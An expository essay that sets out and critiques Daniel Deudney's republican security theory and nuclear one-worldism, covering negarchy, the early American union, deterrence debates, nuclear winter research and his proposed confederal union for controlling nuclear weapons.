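# Daniel Deudney's nuclear one-worldism and its application to AI governance

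## Anarchy, hierarchy and republican restraint

Daniel Deudney, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, argues that people are secure against violence only where they avoid both anarchy, in which no authority stands above the actors, and hierarchy, in which those below an authority cannot check it. Advances in weapons and transport have enlarged the area within which people must avoid both conditions, and Deudney holds that nuclear weapons have extended it to the whole Earth. He proposes a union of states that restrain one another, rather than a world state, which he defines as a single government with a monopoly of the weapons of war.

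Deudney came to the subject through policy work. After a degree at Yale, he spent seven years in Washington, half as a congressional aide and half at the Worldwatch Institute, an environmental think tank, which published his short book *Whole Earth Security* in 1983. The book described how military competition had spread into the deep oceans and near space, and it proposed superpower arms control as the way to security there. In the interview *On Wells, World Government, and Our Possibly Dystopian Space Future* (Deudney, 2016), he ranked it second among his fifty or so publications, behind *Bounding Power* (2007), which follows ideas about security from the Greek city-states to the nuclear age and is the fullest statement of his theory. In 2019 he returned to nuclear one-worldism, the view that nuclear weapons have changed the world so deeply that survival requires an equally deep change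 in world political order. In 2024 he and Devanshu Singh took up artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans in nearly every domain.

Deudney calls the theory republican security theory. In Theory Talks' *Theory Talk #60*, he defines a republic as a political association in which the people are sovereign and mutual limits restrain power, especially violent power.

### When anarchy is tolerable

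Many theorists of international relations treat anarchy, the absence of a government above states, as a constant that leaves each state to look after itself. Deudney asks how much violent harm actors under anarchy can do to each other, which he calls violence interdependence. He grades it as absent, weak, strong or intense, depending on geography and technology. In the Theory Talks interview, he argues that anarchy combined with intense violence interdependence is incompatible with security and requires substantive government. When violence interdependence is weak or strong, he says, anarchy may be nasty, but the actors can live with it.

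Two kingdoms in the age of sail with an ocean between them can raid each other, but an expedition needs months of preparation and weeks at sea, and the ships can carry only so many soldiers. A kingdom that loses a port still has time to raise an army, find allies or make terms, so a ruler who misjudges a rival's intentions usually survives the mistake. If two armed families live a short walk apart in a valley with no court or constable, either can kill the other in a night. Waiting to learn the other's intentions may be fatal, so each family has a reason to strike first, and each knows that the other has it too. The families don't have the distance that restrains the kingdoms, so they have no restraint until they create one.

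According to the political scientist Takashi Inoguchi's (2008) summary of the theory in his review of *Bounding Power*, restraints on violence either come with the material setting, as with a mountain barrier or a lack of advanced weapons, or people have to construct them. Technology removes the restraints that the setting used to supply by increasing how much destruction actors can inflict and how fast they can deliver it. Railways, steamships and aircraft brought Europe's states closer to the position of the two families, and nuclear missiles did the same for everyone.

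Deudney's book distinguishes between a first and a second anarchy, which John J. Reilly explains in a 2007 review that a blog later reposted (Reilly, 2020, *The Long View*). The first anarchy is the state of nature, where everyone is intolerably exposed to everyone else. People leave it by forming states, which then face one another in a second anarchy. The second anarchy was bearable for most of history, but industrial weapons threatened to make it as bad as the first.

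The distinction between strong and intense matters, but the grades are qualitative, and some cases are hard to classify. The European states of 1914, for example, could kill millions of one another's people, but only over several years. A theorist who grades an anarchy only after seeing whether it ends in ruin has not explained the outcome. The nuclear case is easier to grade in advance, since anyone can count the warheads and time the missiles.

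Reilly uses history to criticise the material side of the theory. Deudney recounts, with apparent approval, earlier writers' views on which terrain suits small republics and which suits great monarchies. But Reilly points out that the islands and isolated valleys of East Asia produced nothing like a republic, and that by the sixteenth century the Andes, as broken up as Greece, held one of the most centralised states in history. These are good counterexamples to the idea that terrain determines the regime. They do less damage to the claim about violence interdependence, which concerns the political orders under which people are safe, not whether anyone will build them. This also means that the theory cannot predict that people will provide what security requires. Deudney accordingly expects the nuclear age to bring either a catastrophic war or an exit from anarchy into some form of authoritative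 government.

### Negarchy

Republican writers counted government among the possible sources of violent death, alongside neighbours and foreign armies, because a ruler strong enough to stop people killing each other can also kill them. In the seventeenth century, Thomas Hobbes had recommended roughly that kind of ruler, strong enough to disarm everyone, as the cure for deadly anarchy among close neighbours. Deudney (1995), *The Philadelphian system*, an article on the early United States, cites John Locke's answer that a person exposed to the arbitrary power of one man who commands a hundred thousand is much worse off than a person exposed to a hundred thousand single men.

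Deudney pictures political order as a triangle with corners at anarchy, hierarchy and what he calls negarchy, rather than as the usual line on which less anarchy means more hierarchy. Craninckx (2023), in *A More Perfect Union*, a master's thesis on the *Federalist Papers*, the essays written in defence of the US Constitution, quotes his original definition of negarchy as "the arrangement of institutions necessary to prevent simultaneously anarchy and hierarchy." Defining negarchy by its function is a little too convenient, because any arrangement that allowed either anarchy or hierarchy would not count as negarchy. It is more useful to describe the mechanism. The actors bind one another through institutions, each can block certain acts of the others, and none rules the rest. Deudney applies the word both to the branches of a single government and to relations between whole states.

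States in a balance of power also check one another, but each does so with its own forces and on its own judgement, by arming or changing sides, and war is an ordinary way of keeping the balance. Under negarchy the checks are institutions, such as vetoes, courts, divided control of armed forces and agreed limits on weapons, which stay in place when a government changes its mind. An alliance binds its members chiefly to fight an outsider. It need not limit what they can do to each other, and it may well dissolve once the outsider is gone. A state in the strict sense monopolises violent power within its territory and places everyone there in a hierarchy of authority. In *Binding sovereigns*, Deudney (1996) proposes the word "hier-state" for this, since republics are loosely called states as well.

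Negarchy is hardest to distinguish from the balance of power. Reilly reads Deudney as counting Europe's balance of power among the inventions of republicanism, and infers that the early American union differed from the Europe of the Congress of Vienna only in degree. In *The Philadelphian system*, however, Deudney says that the union shared the balance of power with the European system but differed from it fundamentally. The two readings are compatible if negarchy is a matter of degree, and Deudney writes as if it is when he describes the order he wants for nuclear weapons as almost completely negarchical.

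### The American union, 1787–1861

Deudney's model case is the United States from the Constitutional Convention at Philadelphia to the Civil War. He calls it the Philadelphian system, in contrast to the Westphalian system of sovereign states, named after the 1648 Peace of Westphalia.

The thirteen former colonies had reason to fear each other. None was self-sufficient. Settlers from Connecticut and Pennsylvania had fought over the Wyoming Valley, and some leading Vermonters, still outside the union, talked of a British protectorate or a neutrality like Switzerland's. When debtors in western Massachusetts rebelled under Daniel Shays, the state's militia refused to suppress them. Americans had also just fought a war against a distant government and its standing army, and they did not want to create another at home.

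Several restraints kept the states from becoming rivals. They gave up separate foreign policies, and they could not keep troops in peacetime without the consent of Congress. Federal courts heard disputes between them, and interstate compacts dealt with matters such as extradition. The western territories, which the states might have fought over, entered the union as new states with the same standing as the old ones.

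The founders guarded against the opposite danger, that the states would become subjects, by denying the union a monopoly of legitimate violence. The states had militias and many citizens had guns, which served as a counterweight to any federal army. Congress held the power to declare war. The Convention considered having two executives, modeled on the Roman consuls, but the delegates remembered Rome's defeat under divided command at Cannae and settled on one commander-in-chief. Each state had an equal vote in the Senate whatever its population, and its legislature chose its senators. For a time, legislatures also claimed the right to instruct senators how to vote. Madison described the equal vote as both a recognition of the sovereignty left to the states and a means of preserving it.

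Deudney holds that the people were sovereign in the Philadelphian system and had given separate portions of authority to two sets of governments. Craninckx shows that other scholars of the system disagree with one another about this. Inoguchi also puts popular sovereignty at the centre, while Taesuh Cha writes of states that pooled their sovereignty. Politicians at the time also disputed the question. John C. Calhoun of South Carolina held that the people of each state had remained sovereign, while Daniel Webster and other nationalists held that a national majority was sovereign. The Constitution supplied no agreed way to settle the dispute.

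The union also contained a balance of power between North and South. The number of free and slave states decided control of the Senate, so Congress began admitting new states in pairs. This competition for Senate seats explains a paradox that the historian David Potter noticed. Northern nationalists resisted most plans to enlarge the nation, while southern champions of states' rights, who denied that the union was a nation, wanted to extend it in every direction. After Minnesota and Oregon entered one after the other as free states, the South seemed unable to restore the balance without expansion into the Caribbean. Within two years of Oregon's admission, southern states had begun to secede.

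The collapse exposes two weaknesses in the model. The sectional balance depended on North and South adding states at the same rate, which no constitutional clause could guarantee. The militias, which had helped to keep the federal government from ruling the states, also gave the seceding states the beginnings of an army. The union was also much more hierarchical after the war. The historian James McPherson observed that "the United States" took a plural verb before 1861 and a singular verb after 1865.

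In the model's favour, the union held for some seventy years while it spread across a continent. The National Interest's *In Our Own Image* dates what it calls the first incarnation of the American system to the same period, 1789 to 1861. The union then broke apart over slavery, an extreme hierarchy inside some member states that the union's restraints had done much to protect. That protection seems a more serious problem for the theory than the Civil War itself, because institutions that check governments against one another can leave people inside a member state unprotected. The union's institutions did not protect the Native American nations on the frontier either. Deudney notes the repeated American aggressions against these nations, but he does so to question a different theory, that democracies do not fight each other.

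He also grants that the system owed something to its time and place. An ocean separated it from the great military powers, and settlers who wanted land could migrate or buy it, whereas ancient Athens had conquered it. Deudney attributes the later growth of presidential power to more intense competition with the rest of the world. This fits his theory well, since restraints at home weakened as foreign dangers came closer, and it also suggests that the system needed its isolation. Marquis and Coyne, in *The Philadelphian System and International Federalism*, reject the idea that it could work between nations.

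Culture is another difficulty. Deudney adopts Immanuel Kant's remark that even a nation of demons could maintain a republic if they had understanding, because procedures can replace the virtue that older republics relied on. Reilly thinks this is almost certainly a grave error. Procedures require some honesty and public spirit in the people who operate them, and "The world is full of failed states with splendid constitutions." Mid-century realists held a related view. According to Scheuerman's *The (classical) Realist vision of global reform*, they supported political orders beyond the nation-state, and in the long run even a world state, provided that reformers could also create the "supranational society" to sustain them. The American case does not settle whether procedures are enough, because the founders had both clever procedures and a largely shared English political culture, and nobody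 can say which made the union work. The union later broke along the line where its members' ways of life differed most.

### Realism and liberalism as fragments

Deudney presents all this as a recovery of older republican thought. Realists, who explain world politics by states' struggle for power and security under anarchy, claim Thucydides, Machiavelli, Hobbes and Rousseau as their ancestors. Liberals, who put more hope in trade, democracy and international institutions, trace their ideas to Kant and the nineteenth-century economists. According to Deudney, republicans writing about republics largely invented the main ideas of both schools, and each school inherited part of that republican tradition.

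Realists kept the concern with violence. Early realists also kept the material variable, arguing that the danger of anarchy depended on how easily actors could harm each other. Later realists, above all Kenneth Waltz and the neorealists, dropped this variable and treated anarchy as much the same everywhere. Liberals kept interdependence but studied it mainly in commerce and other peaceful exchange. Deudney complains in the Theory Talks interview that, as a result, neither school analyses violence interdependence. Both schools also came to neglect negarchy. Realists insist that all government is hierarchical by definition, and many liberals study cooperation within anarchy without asking whether enough of it would amount to a different kind of order.

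This is a persuasive description of a gap in the field, and reviewers received the book very warmly. Kupchan (2007) placed *Bounding Power* among the most important recent works on international relations theory, and in 2010 it shared the International Studies Association's Book of the Decade award. Deudney's genealogy is harder to assess. Craninckx, rereading the *Federalist Papers*, finds that the founders did see the outside world as hostile and did want a government balanced between anarchy and tyranny. That supports Deudney on the founders, who matter most to his case, but it does not show that Greeks, Romans and Venetians were contributing to the same theory. Inoguchi objects that Deudney plays down the republican thinking in the histories of many non-Western countries, and he doubts that republicanism should take over realism's primacy. In any case, a theory's pedigree is weak evidence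 for it. If Montesquieu had the material variable and Waltz left it out, the theory still has to be judged by whether including that variable explains more.

Inoguchi also complains that the book anticipates government at the global level but does not make clear how states would get there without the violence and rigid hierarchy that, according to the theory, they should avoid. Deudney has since said that in *Bounding Power* he reconstructed older arguments and deliberately did not extend them.

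## Why nuclear weapons are said to make interstate anarchy unsafe

Nuclear one-worldists hold that violence interdependence is now intense across the whole world. Their argument can run as four numbered steps:

1. Anarchy is incompatible with security where actors can destroy one another quickly.
2. Nuclear weapons, long-range missiles and modern information systems have put the whole planet in that condition.
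3. Neither defence nor deterrence reliably removes the danger.
4. Therefore, if people are to be secure, they must replace anarchy among states or fundamentally alter it.

Premises 1 and 3 are not fully independent. Deterrence, the prevention of attack by threatening unacceptable retaliation, is a way for actors who can destroy one another to keep living under anarchy. Anyone who thinks deterrence works reliably will reject premise 1 as it stands, so the argument depends mostly on premise 3.

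### Repair, reform and revolution

In *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security* (2024), Deudney sorts responses to nuclear weapons into repair, reform and revolution. He aims to summarise the revolutionary school, not to prove it right.

Repairers treat the bomb as one more weapon. They want states to deploy it, prepare to use it and counter it with better weapons, and they see no need for a new world order. Reformers rely on deterrence. They want governments to arrange their forces and make agreements with rivals so that starting a nuclear war stays suicidal. Revolutionaries, the nuclear one-worldists, think neither better weapons nor steadier deterrence is enough. Deudney thinks repair has had the most influence on what nuclear states do. Revolutionary ideas dominated the debate from 1945 to about 1960 and were marginal for most of the Cold War.

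The word "revolution" causes some confusion here because many scholars associate it with the political scientist Robert Jervis. Jervis argued that once both superpowers could retaliate after any first strike, neither could win a war in the ordinary sense, so their leaders had to avoid one. This "nuclear revolution" changes how governments ought to behave, but they keep their arsenals and have no authority above them. Deudney therefore calls it a moderate reform. Jervis accepts much of premise 2 but does not reach the conclusion. If the fear of retaliation keeps the peace, the destructiveness of the weapons is a reason to be careful about changing anything.

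In *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma*, Campbell Craig, who favours a world state, describes another approach that does not fit Deudney's scheme well. Constructivists, who regard anarchy as a product of human thought, hope that people will come to see the use of nuclear weapons as absurd, much as they changed their minds about slavery. Craig objects that nothing would stop people from changing their minds back. He is right, but governments can also abandon treaties and constitutions.

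### Speed and leakage

Premise 2 rests partly on the speed and accuracy of missiles. A ballistic missile can reach almost any place on Earth in under an hour, and satellites and computers have made missiles far more accurate. Deudney says that transport became about four orders of magnitude faster between the railway and the missile. That figure is too high, since a missile at 25,000 kilometres an hour is 250 times as fast as a train at 100. But the smaller increase is enough for the argument, because a government that detects a missile attack has minutes to respond, while kingdoms in the age of sail had weeks or months.

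Deudney also points to the risk that weapons will leak from states to cults, criminal gangs or revolutionary movements. This is weaker evidence for premise 2, because no such group is known to have obtained a nuclear weapon, and one that did could destroy part of a city but not a civilisation. Leakage matters more to premise 3, because a group with no territory offers little to retaliate against. Even under anarchy, however, states can respond by guarding their uranium and plutonium better and sharing intelligence.

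### Nuclear winter

A war that caused a nuclear winter would also harm countries that no missile hit. Burning cities would send up black soot. Sunlight would heat the soot, and the warmed air could carry some of it into the stratosphere, where no rain could wash it out and it could block sunlight for years. Deudney writes that the likely effects of a large nuclear war range from many billions of deaths to human extinction.

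Robock, Xia and Mian (2026) set out the severe view in *Willful ignorance of the global impact of nuclear war*. If a war between India and Pakistan put 5 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere, the world's production of maize, wheat, rice and soybeans would fall by about 12 per cent in the first year. For a war between the United States and Russia that put up 150 million tonnes, they put deaths from famine at about 6 billion. The calculation assumes that international trade stops, that people waste no food and eat crops meant for livestock, and that each country feeds as many people as it can at a minimum ration while the rest starve. It leaves out radiation and the loss of fertiliser and transport, which would make things worse.

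Soot would also damage the ozone layer. According to *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026), even a war between India and Pakistan would cause thousands of extra skin cancer deaths in the United States, China and Russia.

The amount of soot is the most uncertain part of these estimates. According to Cheung, Kushner and colleagues (2025), in *Unexpected land-surface warming following a low-to-moderate forcing hypothetical nuclear war*, a 1990 assessment gave a range of 20 to 290 million tonnes for a full-scale war, but most later studies of such a war used 150. They ran a Canadian climate model with 12 to 24 million tonnes, and more than two-thirds of the soot stayed in the lower layers of the atmosphere and disappeared within the first year. Between the sixth and fifteenth years, the world was on average about 0.6°C cooler with 24 million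 tonnes and 0.2°C cooler with 12. In the weakest case, it warmed briefly in the first summer. Researchers using a British model found stronger early cooling after a small war, with first-year falls of about 1°C across the Northern Hemisphere, 5°C in Russia and 4°C in the United States, and effects lasting about six years (University of Exeter, *Nuclear War at Ukraine-Russia border could trigger years of global climate disruption*).

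Scientists broadly agree that a lot of soot high in the atmosphere would cool the Earth. Ross (2025) explains in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that they disagree about how much soot would get there, and that the split largely follows their employers. University and civilian government researchers tend to expect severe effects, while researchers at the American weapons laboratories tend to expect milder ones. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) compares a team from each side and attributes their opposite conclusions to different assumptions about the source of the soot and the kind of fire. The team from Los Alamos, a weapons laboratory, found no nuclear winter, but it modelled a dry plume. Condensing moisture releases heat that lifts soot higher, so the team may well have underestimated the cooling.

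The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress ordered, did not settle the dispute. Its committee ran no models and estimated no death toll for any war. It proposed that future studies start from wars of 2,000, 400 and 150 warheads and from a single detonation, and it judged that a country would be more likely to use about half its arsenal than all of it. The committee found the largest uncertainties in the fires and their smoke, and in how people would respond. It reported that even for the much-studied case of 5 million tonnes of soot, estimates of how long the soot would last range from two or three years to about eight. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027, according to UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*.

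For the nuclear powers and their allies, Premise 2 does not depend on the effects of soot. *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), CISAC's announcement of a lecture by the atmospheric scientist Brian Toon, puts possible deaths from explosions alone in the hundreds of millions. Environmental damage and social collapse could kill ten times as many, though Toon calls the environmental deaths difficult to predict. For untargeted countries, the premise depends much more on the soot. Human extinction is the least supported outcome. *Extinction of the human species* judges that nuclear war is unlikely to cause it directly, and *No Place to Hide?* suggests that the Southern Hemisphere might fare better than the Northern. Deudney's argument does not require extinction, since a war that killed a tenth of humanity would be enough to call a political order unsafe.

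### The case for deterrence

The part of premise 3 about defence is easier to support. A shield that stopped 95 per cent of 1,000 warheads would still let 50 through. It might also make the other side fear that the shield's owner could strike first and then stop the weakened reply. Craig reports that some strategists think better intelligence, new weapons and missile defences could allow a state to win a limited nuclear war, but they don't deny that a general nuclear war would be a catastrophe.

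Deterrence is much harder to dismiss, and Kenneth Waltz made the boldest case for it. Before nuclear weapons, governments could start wars in the hope of winning with bearable losses, and they often miscalculated. A leader who thinks of attacking a nuclear state hardly needs to calculate, because no likely gain is worth the loss of several cities. Retaliation doesn't have to be certain, since even a modest chance of it is terrifying. A state also doesn't need to match its rival's arsenal, as long as some of its weapons can survive a first strike. In the valley with the two armed families, each family would now have a well-armed cousin hidden in the hills. Neither family could save itself by shooting first, so it would lose the main reason to do so.

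On this view, intense violence interdependence itself restrains states, so premise 1 is false. Waltz even argued that there would never be war in a world full of nuclear-armed states. That claim is too strong, because India and Pakistan fought at Kargil in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons. But the fighting stayed limited, and the United States and the Soviet Union were hostile for four decades without going to war with each other.

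Nuclear winter also strengthens Waltz's case in one respect. Ross recounts that the astronomer Carl Sagan argued that the climatic effects of a successful American first strike could threaten the survival of the United States even if it suffered little retaliation. A leader who believed this would have another reason not to attack. Evidence for nuclear winter therefore makes war look worse, which bears on premise 2, but also makes deliberate war less likely, which bears on premise 3.

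### Accidents, error and Cuba

Deudney replies mainly by pointing to events that no leader would choose. Nuclear weapons and the systems that control them have had accidents, and people reason badly under pressure. He adds that the historical record, especially of the Cuban missile crisis, now makes nuclear war look more likely than people used to think.

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba and imposed a naval blockade. According to Deudney, information released over the last several decades indicates that the crisis came much closer to nuclear use than people had believed, and that "dumb luck" was central to avoiding it. In one well-known episode, American ships dropped small explosive charges to make the Soviet submarine B-59 surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Kennedy and Khrushchev both feared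 nuclear war, as Waltz would expect, but they could not control what a submarine crew out of contact with Moscow would do.

A defender of deterrence can answer that the submarine's crew did not fire and that the two leaders found a way out. Near misses are awkward evidence because they show both that something went wrong and that something else stopped it. This one still seems to support Deudney, because Waltz's mechanism depends on people understanding the danger, and the Americans on the surface did not know what they were risking.

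It is less clear that accidents support revolution over reform. Reformers who favour arms control already think that accidents, speed and failures of reason make simple deterrence too dangerous. They recommend agreements and changes to forces that make a mistaken launch less likely. To get from premise 3 to the conclusion, Deudney needs to show that such measures cannot reduce the danger enough or cannot last.

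Recent history supports Deudney's second point. Robock and colleagues note that New START, the last treaty limiting the largest arsenals, expired in February 2026 with no successor in prospect. Reformers can point out that earlier agreements helped cut the world's stockpile from over 70,000 warheads to roughly 12,000 under interstate anarchy. However, those cuts left enough weapons to destroy the countries involved.

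### What eighty years without nuclear war can show

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. Suppose the chance of nuclear war is the same every year, regardless of what happened in earlier years. If that chance is *p*, the chance of getting through 80 years without nuclear war is (1 − *p*)^80.

| Yearly risk | Chance of 80 years without nuclear war | Chance of at least one nuclear war in the next 100 years |
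|---|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | 92% | 10% |
| 1% | 45% | 63% |
| 2% | 20% | 87% |
| 5% | 2% | over 99% |

Eight decades without nuclear war are strong evidence against a yearly risk of 5 per cent. Even at about 3.7 per cent, the chance of avoiding war for that long would be only one in twenty. Many early one-worldists expected nuclear war soon unless the world's political order changed, and the record counts heavily against that prediction. But it is weak evidence for choosing between lower risks. So long a peace is only about twice as likely with a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent as with a risk of 1 per cent, yet over a century the chance of war would be about 10 per cent in the first case and 63 per cent in the second.

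Assuming a constant yearly risk is also unrealistic. If the Cuban missile crisis carried a one-in-three chance of nuclear war and all other years carried none, the chance of getting through the whole period would be 67 per cent, the same as with a steady yearly risk of 0.5 per cent. Historians therefore have to study the crises themselves to tell a small permanent danger from a rare, very dangerous crisis, because the number of peaceful years is consistent with both. There is also a selection effect, since nobody would be left to count the years after a war that killed everyone, though this matters less if most nuclear wars would leave survivors.

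So Waltz cannot infer from the long peace that deterrence is reliable enough to trust for centuries, nor can Deudney infer from the near misses that it will soon fail. If the yearly risk of nuclear war is close to 1 per cent, premise 3 is right on any sensible standard of reliability. If it is 0.01 per cent, which is also consistent with the record, the chance of war over a century would be about 1 per cent, and many people might prefer that to the dangers of remaking world politics.

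### Necessary, possible or inevitable

Even if all three premises are true, they show only that survival requires a change, not that anyone can or will make it.

Hans Morgenthau, a leading twentieth-century realist, treated these claims separately. As Deudney summarises him, Morgenthau thought a world state was necessary but would remain impossible until people felt an attachment to the world comparable to nationalism within states. Deudney calls this the tragic version of nuclear one-worldism. The position is coherent because people can need something they have no way of getting.

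Alexander Wendt takes almost the opposite view of the future. His 2003 article "Why a World State is Inevitable" argues that individuals and groups struggle for recognition, and that anarchy tends to make war ever more destructive. He thinks these pressures together will push the world through a series of unstable arrangements until a world state forms. Even if he is right, a nuclear war could happen first. If the risk of nuclear war were 1 per cent a year and a world state took a hundred years to form, a nuclear war would more likely than not happen before it did.

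Deudney's best evidence that change is feasible comes from the end of the Cold War. He argues that one-worldist ideas guided the diplomacy of Mikhail Gorbachev and Ronald Reagan, whose governments agreed to far-reaching disarmament. This shows that leaders of heavily armed states can act on such ideas. But they produced only arms control between sovereign states, and much of it is no longer in force.

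The change itself could also be dangerous. Craig describes a dilemma in which the steps needed to remove the danger of nuclear war might make one more likely, because they would disturb an order that nuclear weapons have helped to keep stable. Suppose the transition carried a one-off 10 per cent risk of nuclear war and the new order carried none. If the present yearly risk is 1 per cent, the cumulative risk of keeping the current order would reach 10 per cent in about ten and a half years. If it is 0.1 per cent, that would take about 105 years. The case for acting soon therefore depends on the yearly risk, which the historical record leaves very uncertain, and on how safely states could make the change.

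## Restraint without a world state

Most early nuclear one-worlders thought that states could escape nuclear anarchy only by forming a single world government and giving it the bombs, but they disagreed about how to do this. James Burnham, an American political writer, wanted the United States to destroy the Soviet Union before the Soviets had nuclear weapons, and then to found a world government. A committee in Chicago drafted a constitution for a liberal, democratic and federal world state with wide powers. More cautious federalists would have given the world state only a monopoly on nuclear weapons. According to Deudney, all of them saw that such a government might become a despotism. They proposed many checks and balances, but none looked strong enough to rely on, and they made no further progress on the problem.

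### Tyranny without neighbours

Kant raised this problem in the eighteenth century, as Craig (2008) explains in *The Resurgent Idea of World Government*. Kant saw that when one state among many becomes a tyranny, other states may defeat it and its subjects can flee or find help abroad, but the subjects of a world tyrant would have nowhere to go and nobody outside to help them. For Deudney, a world state with a nuclear monopoly could end the danger of anarchy and still leave people no safer.

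Deudney also thinks that a world order does not need to look like a state. In his 2016 interview, he says that states formed in the past either because one group conquered the rest or because several groups combined against an outside enemy. Nuclear weapons have ruled out conquest, because they make it much easier to destroy a rival than to subdue one. Unless people colonise space, a world government would also have no outside enemy. It would need no foreign policy and no army to match a rival's, and its leaders could not use a foreign threat to justify conscription, heavy taxes or the suppression of dissent.

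This is a good argument that a world authority could be small, but a weaker one that it would stay small. Rulers have often justified repression by pointing to enemies at home, and a nuclear authority could suspect anyone of hiding plutonium. Deudney himself warns that measures against nuclear terrorism erode individual rights.

### From *Whole Earth Security* to a nuclear union

Deudney (1983), in *Whole Earth Security*, ranked military strategies by what would have to go wrong to start a war. It would take a major political misjudgement under mutually assured destruction, but only a major human error under the newer plans for fighting a nuclear war. He expected that governments would later leave the decision to automatic devices, so that a machine malfunction could start the war. He argued that the satellites and sensors that made these strategies possible could also support a different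 kind of security. According to a review in the American magazine RAIN (1984), his plan was for governments to watch one another closely enough that they would depend less on nuclear weapons, and to ban weapons in space to protect the satellites they watched with.

Observation alone is not enough, because a government that can see a rival's missile silos can also aim at them. By 2024 Deudney had added controls on the weapons and on the people who command them. The order he now calls whole earth security would regulate only the most destructive capabilities. Its members would jointly regulate every step in making such weapons, and areas outside any state's territory, such as orbital space, would be neutralised. Realists compare states to billiard balls. Deudney says nuclear weapons have made states as fragile as eggs, and that people should build an egg carton instead of a bigger ball.

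His measures fall into four groups. The most important concerns fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that every nuclear weapon requires. States would make a full inventory of it, stop producing plutonium and cut back uranium enrichment. Deudney says the world's stock would roughly fill a school gymnasium. He considers handing what remained to a global military guardian, or burning and burying it, but expects the nuclear states to resist both. He prefers "virtual arsenals", in which members would dismantle all deployed weapons but keep the means of rebuilding some in isolated, hardened sites with defences against aircraft and missiles. The sites would be alike in every country, and members would monitor one another's. A leader who decided to use a nuclear weapon would then have to wait while people built it.

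The second group of measures would slow the invention of new weapons. States would extend test bans, publish the results of any weapons tests or carry them out jointly, and open their laboratories to one another, as the physicist Niels Bohr proposed early in the nuclear age. Deudney's model is the Antarctic Treaty, under which countries do open science on a disarmed continent and can inspect one another's stations at short notice. He wants these controls applied early in research because new technology would otherwise keep making arms agreements obsolete.

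Under the third group, no leader could order nuclear use without the agreement of at least one other authority, and every member would write matching rules into its own constitution. Leaders and officials who broke them would lose part of their sovereign immunity and could face trial in courts open to everyone. The fourth group uses education and ceremony to keep people from forgetting what the weapons do. Schools in all member states would teach parallel courses, and leaders would meet regularly to swear loyalty to the union's constitution. Deudney even suggests that members might occasionally explode a nuclear weapon in a remote place, with the responsible officials sitting as close as is safe, though this would be hard to reconcile with his test bans.

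*Bounding Power* called the end point a "fully nonhierarchical, fully republican, world federal government", a phrase Craig quotes. In 2024 Deudney says the union should be confederal, not federal, meaning that members would have an explicit right to leave. His union is a mixture, though, because courts that can try individuals are a federal feature. The right to withdraw makes the union safer to join and harder to turn into a tyranny, but that right also gives a government that wants the bomb a lawful way to get it. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which allows withdrawal on three months' notice, and it tested a nuclear device in 2006.

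### If one member rebuilds

Suppose all the members have dismantled their weapons, and the government of a large member secretly decides to rebuild one. It probably could not keep the secret for long. If it used its own storage site, inspectors from other countries would have cameras, seals and radiation detectors at the doors. The leader would also need the second authority named in the constitution to consent or stay silent, and would need help from technicians who knew that a court might try them.

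The government could instead use material that it hid before the first inventory, which is much harder to deal with. In 1996 the US Department of Energy published a history of American plutonium in which the accounts and the measured stock differed by 2.8 tonnes, enough for 350 bombs at 8 kilograms each. Measurement errors and poorly recorded waste can explain such gaps, but an inspector from another country would have trouble telling these causes from a hidden arsenal. Radiation detectors work only over metres, and shielding weakens the signal further. A new reactor or enrichment plant would be easier to find than hidden material. A test ban might not help, because the United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima without first testing the design.

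Deudney does not say how long rebuilding should take, so the following figures are only illustrative. They are based on the assumptions that inspectors need 3 days to notice activity at a storage site, that the other members need 20 days to decide to rebuild their own weapons, and that all members rebuild at the same speed.

| | Rebuilding takes 60 days | Rebuilding takes 180 days |
|---|---:|---:|
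| Storage site: warning before the first bomb | 57 days | 177 days |
| Storage site: period when only the violator has a bomb | 23 days | 23 days |
| Hidden bomb, then revealed: warning | none | none |
| Hidden bomb, then revealed: period when only the violator has one | 80 days | 200 days |

Slower rebuilding gives the others more time to stop a violator who uses a monitored site. It does not shorten the violator's monopoly, which lasts as long as the others take to notice and decide. If the violator already has a hidden bomb, slower rebuilding makes the monopoly longer, so members cannot simply make the delay as long as possible. They could commit to rebuilding automatically after an alarm, but then a false alarm might set off the arms race they formed the union to prevent.

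In the meantime they could publish the evidence, cut off trade, charge the officials responsible or attack the site with conventional weapons. Such attacks have precedents. Skeptic's *80 Years Since Nagasaki* cites research finding that between 1945 and 2001 a state's risk of attack rose as it came closer to acquiring nuclear weapons. But a great power with a large army would be harder to attack, and the hardening and missile defences that protect every site from a surprise attack would protect the violator's site too. The courts would need someone to arrest the accused, most likely the violator's own police. Deudney provides for no general enforcer and names no body to declare a breach.

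The other members would still have some protection. A violator with a few bombs would struggle to destroy hardened sites in many countries at once, and the members could use any surviving sites to build weapons for retaliation. Deudney, following the writer Jonathan Schell, thinks deterrence would persist in this recessed form. The union would therefore still rest on deterrence, though retaliation would be slower than it is today. If its members failed to act, the world would probably return to something like the present arsenals, after a dangerous interval in which only one state had bombs.

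### Craig's objection and the plans of 1946

Craig argues that only an order with a monopoly on the weapons of war can solve the problem. Nuclear weapons are small and easy to hide, and a few of them can decide a war. An authority responsible for stopping every state from rebuilding them would have to be able to search and coerce great powers, which would already make it a hierarchy. Without that ability, the union would have to tolerate violators or fight them. If Russia or China stayed outside, the members would need to keep their own nuclear weapons, and the world would remain in anarchy.

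Craig also asks who would run the union, and answers that only the United States has the resources to set it up. Deudney had encouraged this reading in a 2012 paper with John Ikenberry that called for the United States to lead the way to a worldwide liberal order. Craig thinks that Russia and China would see the union as American rule and refuse to join. Deudney could wait for them to become liberal, but that is hard to reconcile with his claim that the danger is urgent. Or the United States could seek enough nuclear superiority to force them to join, but that would risk the war the union is meant to prevent and, if it worked, would produce a hierarchy.

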